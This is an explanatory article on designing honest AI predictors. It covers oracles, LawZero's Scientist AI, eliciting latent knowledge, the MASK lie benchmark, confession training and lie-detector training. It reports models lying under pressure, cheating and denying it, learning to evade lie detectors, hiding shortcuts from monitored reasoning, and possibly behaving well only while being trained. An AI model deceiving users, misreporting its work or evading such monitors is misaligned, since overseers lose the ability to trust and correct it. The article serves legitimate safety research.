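The oracle must also optimize only for accuracy on the current question. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle optimizing for accuracy over its whole lifetime could distort an answer to get easier questions later. A counterfactual oracle could do this too, because people read most of its answers and then decide what to ask next. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many kinds of training would produce the narrower objective by default, but they knew of no way to guarantee it or test for it. Oracles with either objective would give the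 same answers in training where answers don't affect later questions.

The design doesn't strictly need a reward. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, explains that a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can also give counterfactual answers. Such a system isn't asked to maximise anything, but people would still rely on what it learned from unread answers carrying over to the ones they read.

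### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle limits the means of influencing people rather than removing the incentive. Its makers write a list of permitted answers and check that none would be dangerous to read. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. An answer on the scale from 0 to 100 that the minister's staff might use carries slightly less than 7 bits of information, where one bit is enough to choose between two options.

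People read every answer, so the minister always gets one, and the oracle can learn from all of them. Suppose she asks which company on a list of N will have the best-performing shares next week. If the oracle's choice finishes in position r, its reward could be (N − r)/(N − 1). With 26 companies, first place earns 1, third place earns 0.92 and last place earns 0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke think this design can also handle questions whose answers are hard to check. To find the most promising of several research projects, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. But judges may favour a project if they know the oracle recommended it, so the funder should not tell them which one it chose.

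The drawback of the restriction is that the oracle can't explain its answers. A user can't ask it for an argument, a plan or a design unless somebody has already put one on the list of allowed answers.

A short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because a one-bit answer can start a bank run. Suppose the minister publishes a yes-or-no answer, and the oracle scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If depositors react to "no" and "yes" as they did to the low and high forecasts, "no" is right 90% of the time and "yes" 99%. The oracle scores higher on average by answering "yes", although neither word would look dangerous to someone checking the list.

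Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers don't depend on anyone knowing them, or else questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank to the list of possible answers, and call a question top answer preserving if the answer that would have scored best had the oracle left a blank also scores best when people read it. The bank question fails this test if a blank leaves the chance of a run at 10%, because "no" would have scored best then, but "yes" scores best when depositors read the answer. If hearing "yes" raised the chance only to 30%, "no" would be best in both cases and the question would qualify. For questions that qualify, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one, without anyone having to hide anything. But somebody must judge beforehand how people will react, and a mistake could bring back the incentive to steer.

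Very short predictions can influence people. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants repeatedly faced Newcomb's problem, choosing one box or two while an AI system predicted their choices. Participants were not told that the system followed a fixed policy of either always predicting one box or always predicting two. When it always predicted two, participants chose two more often over time, so its accuracy rose significantly even though it had learned nothing. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable when it always predicted one. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines what one of the boxes contains, so participants may have been responding partly to the likely payoff and not just to the system's apparent authority.

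Low-bandwidth oracles also need a reward that ends with each question. An oracle rewarded over a whole series could give answers that were harmless individually but harmful together. Using separate oracles doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the makers are confident that all 32 possible 5-bit messages are safe, but the minister's question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. She could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but checking the 32 messages individually doesn't establish that all 1,024 pairs are safe. The name of a bank and the word "collapses" might each be harmless, but together they could start a run.

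If the minister can check the first half and settle the reward for it before she asks for the second, neither oracle can gain from the combined message. If she can check only the complete answer, the oracles' rewards depend on the same later events. Each could then contribute half of a message whose effect on her would earn both of them more than an accurate answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into small parts and check one at a time. This excludes many questions whose parts make sense only together.

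Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to whole conversations. Their agent's reward is final before the human operator leaves the room, so nothing the operator does afterwards can increase it. They prove that the agent will probably end up with no incentive to influence the outside world, but the proof applies only in the long run, relies on an assumption about how much memory accurate models of the world need, and concerns an algorithm that requires far too much computation to run. During the conversation, the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and it has to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

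## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

The oracle designs in the previous section control which answers earn a reward and how long they can be. They don't determine what kind of system the training produces, which was Wei Dai's concern. Scientist AI, a proposal from LawZero, would change the training itself. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. The central component of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a statement such as "the dam will fail within ten years" and returns the probability that it is true.

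The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presented the idea of a predictor with no stake in outcomes, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* developed it into a partly formal safety argument in 2026. The argument is that training gives a system no reason to distort its answers if nothing in the training depends on what those answers cause. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of the actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. An oracle mainly lacks actions, whereas Scientist AI would have few actions and no preferences, but as much intelligence as its makers could give it.

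### Turning "X" into "A said X"

Language models first learn by predicting human text. People write to persuade, flatter and bargain, and they are often wrong, so a model that imitates them well can learn to do the same. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that models become more likely to behave badly after training on text that mentions bad behaviour.

Scientist AI would learn from rewritten sources instead. If a contractor's brochure states that the minister's dam is sound, the sentence in the training data would read "The contractor's March brochure stated that the dam is sound." That sentence is true even if the dam is cracked. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proved results would enter the data as plain facts. Everything else would become a "communication act", a record of who said what and when. Fornasiere and colleagues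 imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while a model trained on the rewritten text would mostly learn about the people who make them.

Training then has to recover the facts behind the claims. Whenever the data contain "A said X", a second component, the Explainer, must offer "X is true" as one possible reason why A said it, and the Predictor gives that statement a probability. Suppose the earlier evidence makes a crack in the dam 10% likely, and contractors call 95% of sound dams sound, but also 80% of cracked ones. By Bayes' rule, the brochure changes the chance of a crack to

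(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086,

so it makes little difference. An independent inspector then reports a crack, as inspectors do for 90% of cracked dams and 5% of sound ones, and the chance rises to about 63%. The Predictor would have to learn these rates from its data.

But most of what the Predictor sees will be claims. When the minister asks about the statement "the dam is sound", the Predictor might interpret it as "people say the dam is sound". Bengio's team assumes that the Predictor will adopt the factual interpretation because it explains the evidence more simply. A single crack accounts for the inspector's report, the repair bill and the damp patch in the gallery, which would otherwise need separate explanations. This assumption is plausible for dams but seems less secure for subjects where nearly all the evidence is testimony and the witnesses copy one another.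 The team leaves it for researchers to test, for example by comparing the Predictor's answers to "X" and "A said X", or to paraphrases of the same claim. The team also sets out requirements for the rewriting step but doesn't supply an algorithm that meets them.

### Learning from a fixed record

The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of starting beliefs called the prior. The prior is meant to be broad and to favour simple explanations. The training objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior, and reaches zero only when they all match. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions like the minister's, so any real Predictor would only approximate it.

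Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on the effects of the system's deployed answers. This rules out rewarding answers because users like them, which can teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also rules out releasing several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often. In the bank example, developers would keep the version that caused a run by announcing a 99% chance of one. Later training data can include the bank run, but only as an ordinary record of something that happened.

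The formal definition uses symmetry. When futures follow from the same past and are interchangeable under the prior, consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor the same way after the labels of those futures are swapped. In one of the paper's examples, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Within limits, the chance of a step to the right equals whatever chance the Predictor announces, so every forecast is accurate and requiring accuracy can't prevent steering. To bring the marker to +5 from anywhere, the Predictor would have to favour steps to the right at both +3 and −3. A predictor that respects the symmetry can't do this, because if it favours right at +3, it must favour left by the same amount at −3. It could still steer the marker towards 0, because that policy stays the same when left and right are swapped.

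How much protection this gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world contains, which the paper does not examine. A bank run and a quiet week are not symmetric, so symmetry alone doesn't determine whether the Predictor should announce 10% or 99%. The rule also doesn't constrain customers. If they choose between two firms' predictors by track record, they can still favour the gloomy firm from the bank example, even though both firms followed the rule in training.

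### An honest predictor can be wrong

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines honesty as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The prior, the data and the kinds of model available determine the Predictor's answers, and preferences about the effects of those answers play no part. An honest Predictor can still be mistaken if its data are thin, its prior is poor or it has too little computing power.

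Unlike the definition from Evans and colleagues, this definition compares the system's answers with what the evidence supports, so it doesn't require anyone to find out what the system believes. But nobody can calculate the posterior for a hard question, so nobody can check the answer against it directly. The paper also accepts that the definition allows the Predictor's internal workings to contain conclusions that never appear in its answers. The next section covers this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

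The paper pays particular attention to confident mistakes. One version of its standard counts a failure whenever the Predictor gives a statement more than a 95% chance when the evidence supports less than 90%, or less than a 5% chance when the evidence supports more than 10%. With enough computing, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people actually ask. This follows almost directly from the paper's assumption that the Predictor's answers to those questions converge on the posterior. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be badly overconfident on some unusual questions.

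### Checking for harm before release

Before the Predictor's number is released, ordinary program code, which the paper calls the Scaffold, queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the number is released and if nothing is released. If releasing the number would raise the risk too much, the Scaffold returns "noprediction". LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no number.

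The check measures how much publishing a forecast would raise the log-odds of a harm, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the bank example, the harm is a run, which has a 10% chance without a forecast, or odds of 1 to 9. Publishing 99% would raise the odds to 99 to 1, which is 891 times higher, an increase of about 6.8 in the natural logarithm. Publishing 10% would leave the odds unchanged. Both forecasts are self-consistent, so the Scaffold can use this comparison to pick the safer one.

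This works only if withholding an answer is safe. If depositors heard that the system had refused to discuss their bank, they might panic anyway. The check would then compare the forecast with a baseline that was already bad, so publishing a forecast of 99% would seem to add little risk. With the dam, withholding an answer could leave a crack unrepaired. The paper assumes that silence is the cautious choice and says that other cases need separate analysis.

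Small increases can also accumulate. If each answer raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.1 and the effects add up, 50 answers raise it by 5. That multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a 1% risk into a 60% risk, even though every answer might have passed the check. The paper therefore requires a separate showing that the whole series is safe, and suggests giving the system a total risk budget.

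### How likely a dangerous predictor is

A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would be safe if the harm check were good enough to make the posterior's own answers safe. In practice, training produces an imperfect predictor, and some imperfect predictors make errors that would let a serious harm through. The main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces one of these.

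The paper calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount compared with permanent silence. It then groups predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Two quantities determine the bound:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, when the predictors come from random initialization, before any training.
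- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, within any band and at any stage.

At any stage of training, the probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum over bands of the probability of being in the band times the dangerous fraction there. That fraction is never more than C_bad × R_shell, and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

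If one in a billion predictors in the worst band is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The safety case therefore depends on both factors being small. Nobody has measured either in a real system, and the paper says neither can be computed directly in practice.

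The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users through 100 critical turns each, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. A geometric version of the argument treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction. If the space has a billion dimensions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm, those 10,000 account for one part in 100,000 of the squared error on average. Large departures from this average become exponentially rarer as the number of dimensions grows.

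The fraction in the first calculation is tiny mainly because the calculation assumes that errors are independent. Errors in neural networks often share a cause. If one predictor in a hundred failed to recognise a certain style of manipulation, it might miss all 10,000 dangerous turns, and the fraction would be one in a hundred. According to the paper, its theorem doesn't assume independence, and the fraction could be far larger if harmful errors lie along directions where the training loss barely changes. But without independence, the tiny number is only an illustration, and the paper contains no estimate to replace it.

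The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal about harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Researchers could check for this by testing whether anything training responds to, such as the slope of the loss, also predicts which networks are dangerous. They could also search directly for dangerous predictors with a given loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though a failed search wouldn't prove it. Estimating R_shell by sampling is also difficult, because it concerns untrained networks in each band, and a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

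Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a weaker result in the paper's appendix. It shows that the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training if the Predictor converges to the posterior and the harm check is good enough. The result does not guarantee that a system deployed before that limit is safe.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that arises within the Predictor through coordinated errors. It doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power. For example, if nobody ever inspected the dam's eastern wall, an honest Predictor might wrongly predict that the dam is safe. The theorem also doesn't cover harm caused by an official who uses accurate forecasts to time a fraud, a user who designs questions to trick the system, or several predictors that react to one another's answers.

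It also doesn't cover biased inputs. Someone who chose the documents or the prior to produce a particular answer could steer the minister even if the Predictor were perfectly honest by the paper's definition. Rewriting the sources helps a little, because a forged inspection report enters the data only as a record that someone wrote it, and the Predictor can assign a probability to forgery as an explanation. Rewriting doesn't help if someone attacks the rewriting step itself.

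The theorem also does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, although LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as the direction of its current research. The Predictor's first intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The estimate would then take effect immediately, without a person reading it.

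Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and other code compares those estimates with fixed thresholds. They treat the Predictor as one safeguard alongside limits on the agent's permissions, independent checks, monitoring and human approval.

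### Influence without a motive

Even if the whole argument holds, a disinterested Predictor will still influence people, as a counterfactual oracle does. LawZero describes what its pipeline produces as "neither sycophant nor schemer", and also not a saint, because the Predictor can judge whether an action would break a moral principle without caring about the principle.

Part of that influence moves to the people who write the release criteria. They decide which harms count, and so which true answers the minister never sees. If they listed "public loss of confidence in the government" as a harm, the system could withhold accurate forecasts that embarrassed her, and the Predictor would still be honest. A list of harms is easier to inspect than a goal hidden in a network's weights, but only if someone outside the ministry can read the list. The paper leaves the choice of harms to humans. A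 gradual change in the minister's own opinions would trigger the check only if someone had listed it as a harm.

Explanations are another way the system can influence the minister. It can return the statements that the Explainer used along with the number, so that she can see why it gives the dam a 40% chance of failing. Fornasiere and colleagues hold the component that generates arguments to a lower safety standard than the one that judges them. They think it doesn't matter if some arguments are misleading or self-serving, as long as the judging component evaluates them neutrally. That seems reasonable when only the final number leaves the system, but if the minister also reads the arguments, they can influence her directly. The Predictor can attach a low probability to a false statement, but this doesn't ensure that the Explainer has selected true ones fairly.

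### Objections and replies

A predictor that ignores how its forecasts affect events will get many forecasts wrong, but one that accounts for those effects might use them to influence outcomes. LawZero therefore separates predicting from choosing what to announce. The Predictor answers questions such as "What would the chance of a bank run be if you announced 10%?", and the Scaffold then looks for an announcement that matches the probability it would produce. LawZero doesn't use these hypothetical outcomes as rewards in training. Getting the hypothetical answers right remains difficult, as it does in Heitzig's proposal, and Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem. Bengio's team suggests creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data, but it is unclear how well the lessons would carry over to a real bank.

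Another objection is that a system that only observes can't always identify causes. Suppose towns with more flood wardens suffer more flood damage. The wardens might be useless, or towns that flood often might hire more of them. A system that acts could test this by assigning wardens at random. The reply is that the Predictor can learn from other people's experiments, since its data would include medical studies and replicated measurements. It can also rule out causes that come after their effects, and it assumes that past mechanisms will continue to operate. When several causal explanations fit the data, it should report its uncertainty.

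This answers the claim that such a system couldn't learn causes at all, but it doesn't help when nobody has run the decisive experiment. The Predictor's answer can then only be uncertain, and a person or separate software has to gather the evidence. The paper allows the Scaffold to search databases and run simulations under explicit rules. That keeps the goal-directed part visible, but a rival system that learned by acting freely might advance faster, and developers would feel pressure to copy it.

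The hardest objection to answer is that a goal might arise inside the network during training, even though nothing rewards it. A network that predicts people well must model their plans and deceptions, and some internal process might pursue an aim of its own while predicting accurately enough to escape notice. Fornasiere and colleagues reply that training starts from a random network, which has no coherent goals, and moves towards a target that also has none. They also argue that the posterior can contain a model of a schemer without being one, and that a goal which shaped the Predictor's explanations should be visible in them. A goal that never appeared in words would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which is dangerous and rare under the theorem.

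But a hidden goal is a shared cause that would coordinate errors. Ten thousand mistakes are unlikely to line up by coincidence, but a single internal process could produce them all by underestimating risk whenever that serves the goal. Training the predictor doesn't reward such a process, which is an advantage over training on users' approval. The size of this advantage depends on C_bad and R_shell, so the theorem mostly restates the disagreement in measurable terms rather than resolving it.

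The last objection applies even if the Predictor has no goals. If the minister asks how to end deaths from flooding, the plan most likely to work might be to build an autonomous AI system that controls every reservoir. The Predictor could honestly give this plan an 85% chance of success, and she might follow it. LawZero can reply that the Predictor only evaluates plans that someone else proposes, and that the harm check would assess the effects of releasing the figure. Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. These measures help when the danger is foreseeable and somebody has listed it as a harm, but they don't remove the underlying problem, which is that a good answer to an ambitious question may be to build something less restricted than the Predictor.

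### What LawZero has tested

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments. LawZero's announcement calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee", and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. The Predictor would not start from an existing language model, so tests on today's chatbots can provide only indirect evidence. As a shortcut, the paper suggests retraining an existing model on rewritten sources with the new objective to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

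*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, an experimental paper by Fornasiere and colleagues published by LawZero, examines the related question of whether language models can recognise disturbances to their own internal activity. The disturbances studied were random noise and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Developers have used dropout in training, so a model that detects it might be able to detect when it is being trained. That would matter for any safety argument based on behaviour in training, because a model with a hidden goal could behave well then and differently afterwards. The paper studies ordinary language models, and it neither supports nor refutes the claim that consequence-invariant training would prevent such a goal from forming.

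Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail for other AI systems. A guardrail can be tested against actions whose results are already known, so the demonstrations could show whether the Predictor's estimates of harm are calibrated. Estimating C_bad and R_shell would instead require training many predictors separately and deliberately searching for dangerous ones among them.

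## Testing whether a model says what it believes

Honesty is harder to test than accuracy, because the examiner has to know what the system believes as well as what is true. Suppose a minister's AI system believes a dam is cracked but tells her it is sound. If the dam is in fact sound, the system has lied, but an accuracy test would mark its answer correct.

### A reporter that answers as its trainers would

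*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions it could take, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the system must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model uses but doesn't report.

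The natural remedy is to ask. Developers could add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do well in this training:

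- A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into terms people understand. If the predictor's calculations include a theft, it reports a theft.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and reports that.

In the training cases, people can see what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the question matters most. The developers can't add such cases to the training data because they would label them wrongly.

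Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose engineers train a reporter on 1,000 dams and mislabel 20 of them. A perfect direct translator's answers would differ from the labels on those 20 dams, while a perfect human simulator would reproduce the engineers' mistakes and match every label, so training would favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they keep looking if they find one plausible way a method could fail. They don't argue that training usually produces human simulators. They consider extra cameras sensible but insufficient, since a capable enough planner might fool those too.

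The minister's system can't plan a theft, because it can't act, but it could still have the reporter problem. It might infer from the pattern of readings at the dam that a pressure gauge has failed, and yet answer as an engineer who trusted the gauge would.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later held a competition for solutions. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with the diamond stolen and the camera hacked. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so rewarding reporters whose answers differ would count against it. But a reporter could earn that reward by changing its wording slightly and still hide the theft. LawZero's practice of separating "X" from "A said X" is another partial solution, since it gives a predictor different ways to express a fact and a person's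 opinion about it.

### Measuring lies under pressure

Most experiments on language models use a simpler stand-in for latent knowledge, the answer a model gives when it has no reason to lie. The MASK benchmark, whose definition of belief appeared in the first section, compares this answer with what the model says under pressure. Ren and colleagues, who built the benchmark, published 1,000 of its 1,500 examples and held back the other 500 to detect models that had merely learned the public ones.

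Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A person wrote a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false about that proposition. In some examples, the model's instructions contain a fact and encourage it to tell the user something different. In others, a user asks for invented statistics, or for the next part of a draft that already contains falsehoods.

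The test then has three steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. The researchers ask it about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers don't agree, they record that the model has no belief on the matter, and so can't have lied about it.
3. A second language model identifies which version of the proposition each answer asserts, and a program compares the versions. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

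The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. Small differences between scores therefore mean little, but the differences between models were large. Among 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of examples, because many responses were evasive or concerned matters on which the model had no stable belief.

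The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier responses were true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. This is good evidence that the benchmark detects more than confusion. The test doesn't solve the vault problem, though, because a human simulator could give the same popular but mistaken answer with and without pressure.

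Scores have risen considerably since then. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, gives each model an honesty score of 100 minus the percentage of lies. By October 2026, four models were statistically tied for first place with scores from 94.2 to 96.3, including Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode at 95.3. GPT-4.5 Preview scored 56.9, and several models scored in the 40s.

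Not every developer's models have improved. The Decoder reported that the lie rate rose from 43% for xAI's Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 46% without it.

A high score is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because a model gets credit when it evades the question or has no definite belief. Scale Labs estimates that these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If that range applies to the top model, it was plainly honest in 61% to 71% of examples, and in most of the rest it didn't commit to an answer or had no definite belief to contradict.

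### Whether less capable models are more honest

Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, on a scale from −1 (reversed orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). This might suggest that the minister would get a more honest adviser by choosing a weaker model.

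Part of the relation could come from how the score is calculated. Suppose two models each lie about half of the propositions on which they have a belief, and never evade a question. If the larger model has stable beliefs about 90% of the propositions and the smaller one about 60%, the larger lies in 45% of examples and the smaller in 30%. Their honesty scores are then 55 and 70, although they are equally willing to contradict their beliefs. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. When a LessWrong reader suggested comparing only honest answers with lies, Ren and colleagues replied that an appendix to their paper has a similar measure, which excludes cases without a belief. The correlation of −0.60 uses the ordinary score.

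Later results also show that smaller or less capable models are not always more honest. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scores 61.4, compared with 51.9 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 72.3, well below its more capable successor, Claude Sonnet 4. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9% of MASK examples, far more than Grok 4, even though xAI described it as weaker than Grok 4 in skills that could be misused. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment based on MASK in which honesty varied widely even among models of similar size and accuracy, and attributes this to differences in design and training between model families.

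Letting a model reason for longer has no consistent effect either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3 without extended reasoning and 82.1 with it. The difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash is half a point. o3-mini scores slightly lower at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, although the margins of error overlap.

A less capable model is less accurate and may have fewer firm beliefs to contradict, but neither makes it more honest. If a developer removed medical knowledge from the minister's system, as in the filtering experiments described earlier, its honesty score on medical questions might well rise. The system would no longer hold stable beliefs about medicine, so some of its false answers would be mistakes instead of lies, but the minister would be no better informed.

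### Rewarding a separate confession

Telling a model to be honest is the simplest way to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues found that an instruction to be honest and truthful raised honesty scores by 12.2 percentage points for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and by 8.8 for one with 13 billion. They also trained the models so that their internal activity looked more like that of a model instructed to be honest. This raised scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively, but both models still lied often.

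Training can make a model dishonest because developers usually reward an answer for many qualities at once, so a confident bluff can score better than an admission of failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession", a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and names anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

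In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence, although it had not counted carefully. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all answers rather than of violations, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

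A judge has to score the confessions too, and the model could learn to deceive that judge. OpenAI tested this by training both the answers and the confessions with a weak judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to fool this judge with its answers, which a stronger judge rated lower as training went on. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge.

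That seems plausible when the judge can see the evidence. If the minister's system confesses that it saw no inspection reports later than March, the judge can check this against the documents it had. If it claims that it really believed the dam was sound, the judge has nothing to check, and a false claim would be as easy to write as a true one. OpenAI also found that most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also come after the misbehaviour, so they don't prevent it. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

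Models without such training are often less forthcoming. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### Training with a lie detector

A lie detector for a language model is a small program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its current answer is deceptive, so it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. Such detectors can be very accurate on examples like those they were trained on, which makes it tempting to use them in training the model itself. The danger is that the model will learn to evade the detector rather than to be honest.

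*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether a model says what it believes, using about 65,000 invented conversations. In one, the chief financial officer of an app company asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened recently. The system's notes mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The honest answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

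The researchers trained a detector on 5% of the examples, where they knew which answers were lies. They then simulated reviewers who preferred a pleasing lie unless the detector flagged it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a lie chosen at random earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is more than 1 only if t is below one-third. Against a detector that caught 70% of lies, the average lie would earn −0.1, and honesty would appear to be the better policy.

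A model can learn which lies escape detection. In a training method called GRPO, it writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained this way deceived in more than 85% of their answers. In one case, training against a detector that caught 57% of lies produced a model that lied 93% of the time, while training against one that caught 95% produced a model that lied 8% of the time.

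A different method, DPO, led to less deception. It uses a fixed set of paired answers, so the model gets no feedback on lies it invents. With detectors of realistic accuracy, these models lied in under 25% of answers. A strong penalty for drifting from an earlier, honest version of the model also reduced deception under GRPO. When this penalty was very weak, the model learned to escape detection by opening every answer with a warning that it was responding with caution, followed by something about "initial reports".

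Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, and a separate detector, kept out of training, to check the result. These conditions may be difficult to meet because developers prefer methods with more exploration, which usually produce better models, and the penalty for drifting from the original model may be impractical at the largest scale. The experiments used one set of conversations, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters and some previous training in honesty. Cundy and Gleave counted a statement as a lie only if the earlier conversation directly contradicted it, so the results don't cover lies about things the model knew from elsewhere.

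### When lower rates aren't honesty

A model's measured lie rate can fall without the model becoming more honest. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tries to remove deception by training models on examples of what they should stop doing. The main method halved the lie rate of two reasoning models on MASK examples they had not trained on, although similar examples made up 13% to 18% of the training set. A variant also produced low lie rates for one of the models, QwQ, but the paper concludes that these "are not honesty". Under pressure, 32% of QwQ's attempts at reasoning never ended, and about 10% of its replies answered a question that nobody had asked.

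Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, which gives developers another way to learn what a model knows about its own conduct. In October 2026, Google reported that in one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as its answers (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

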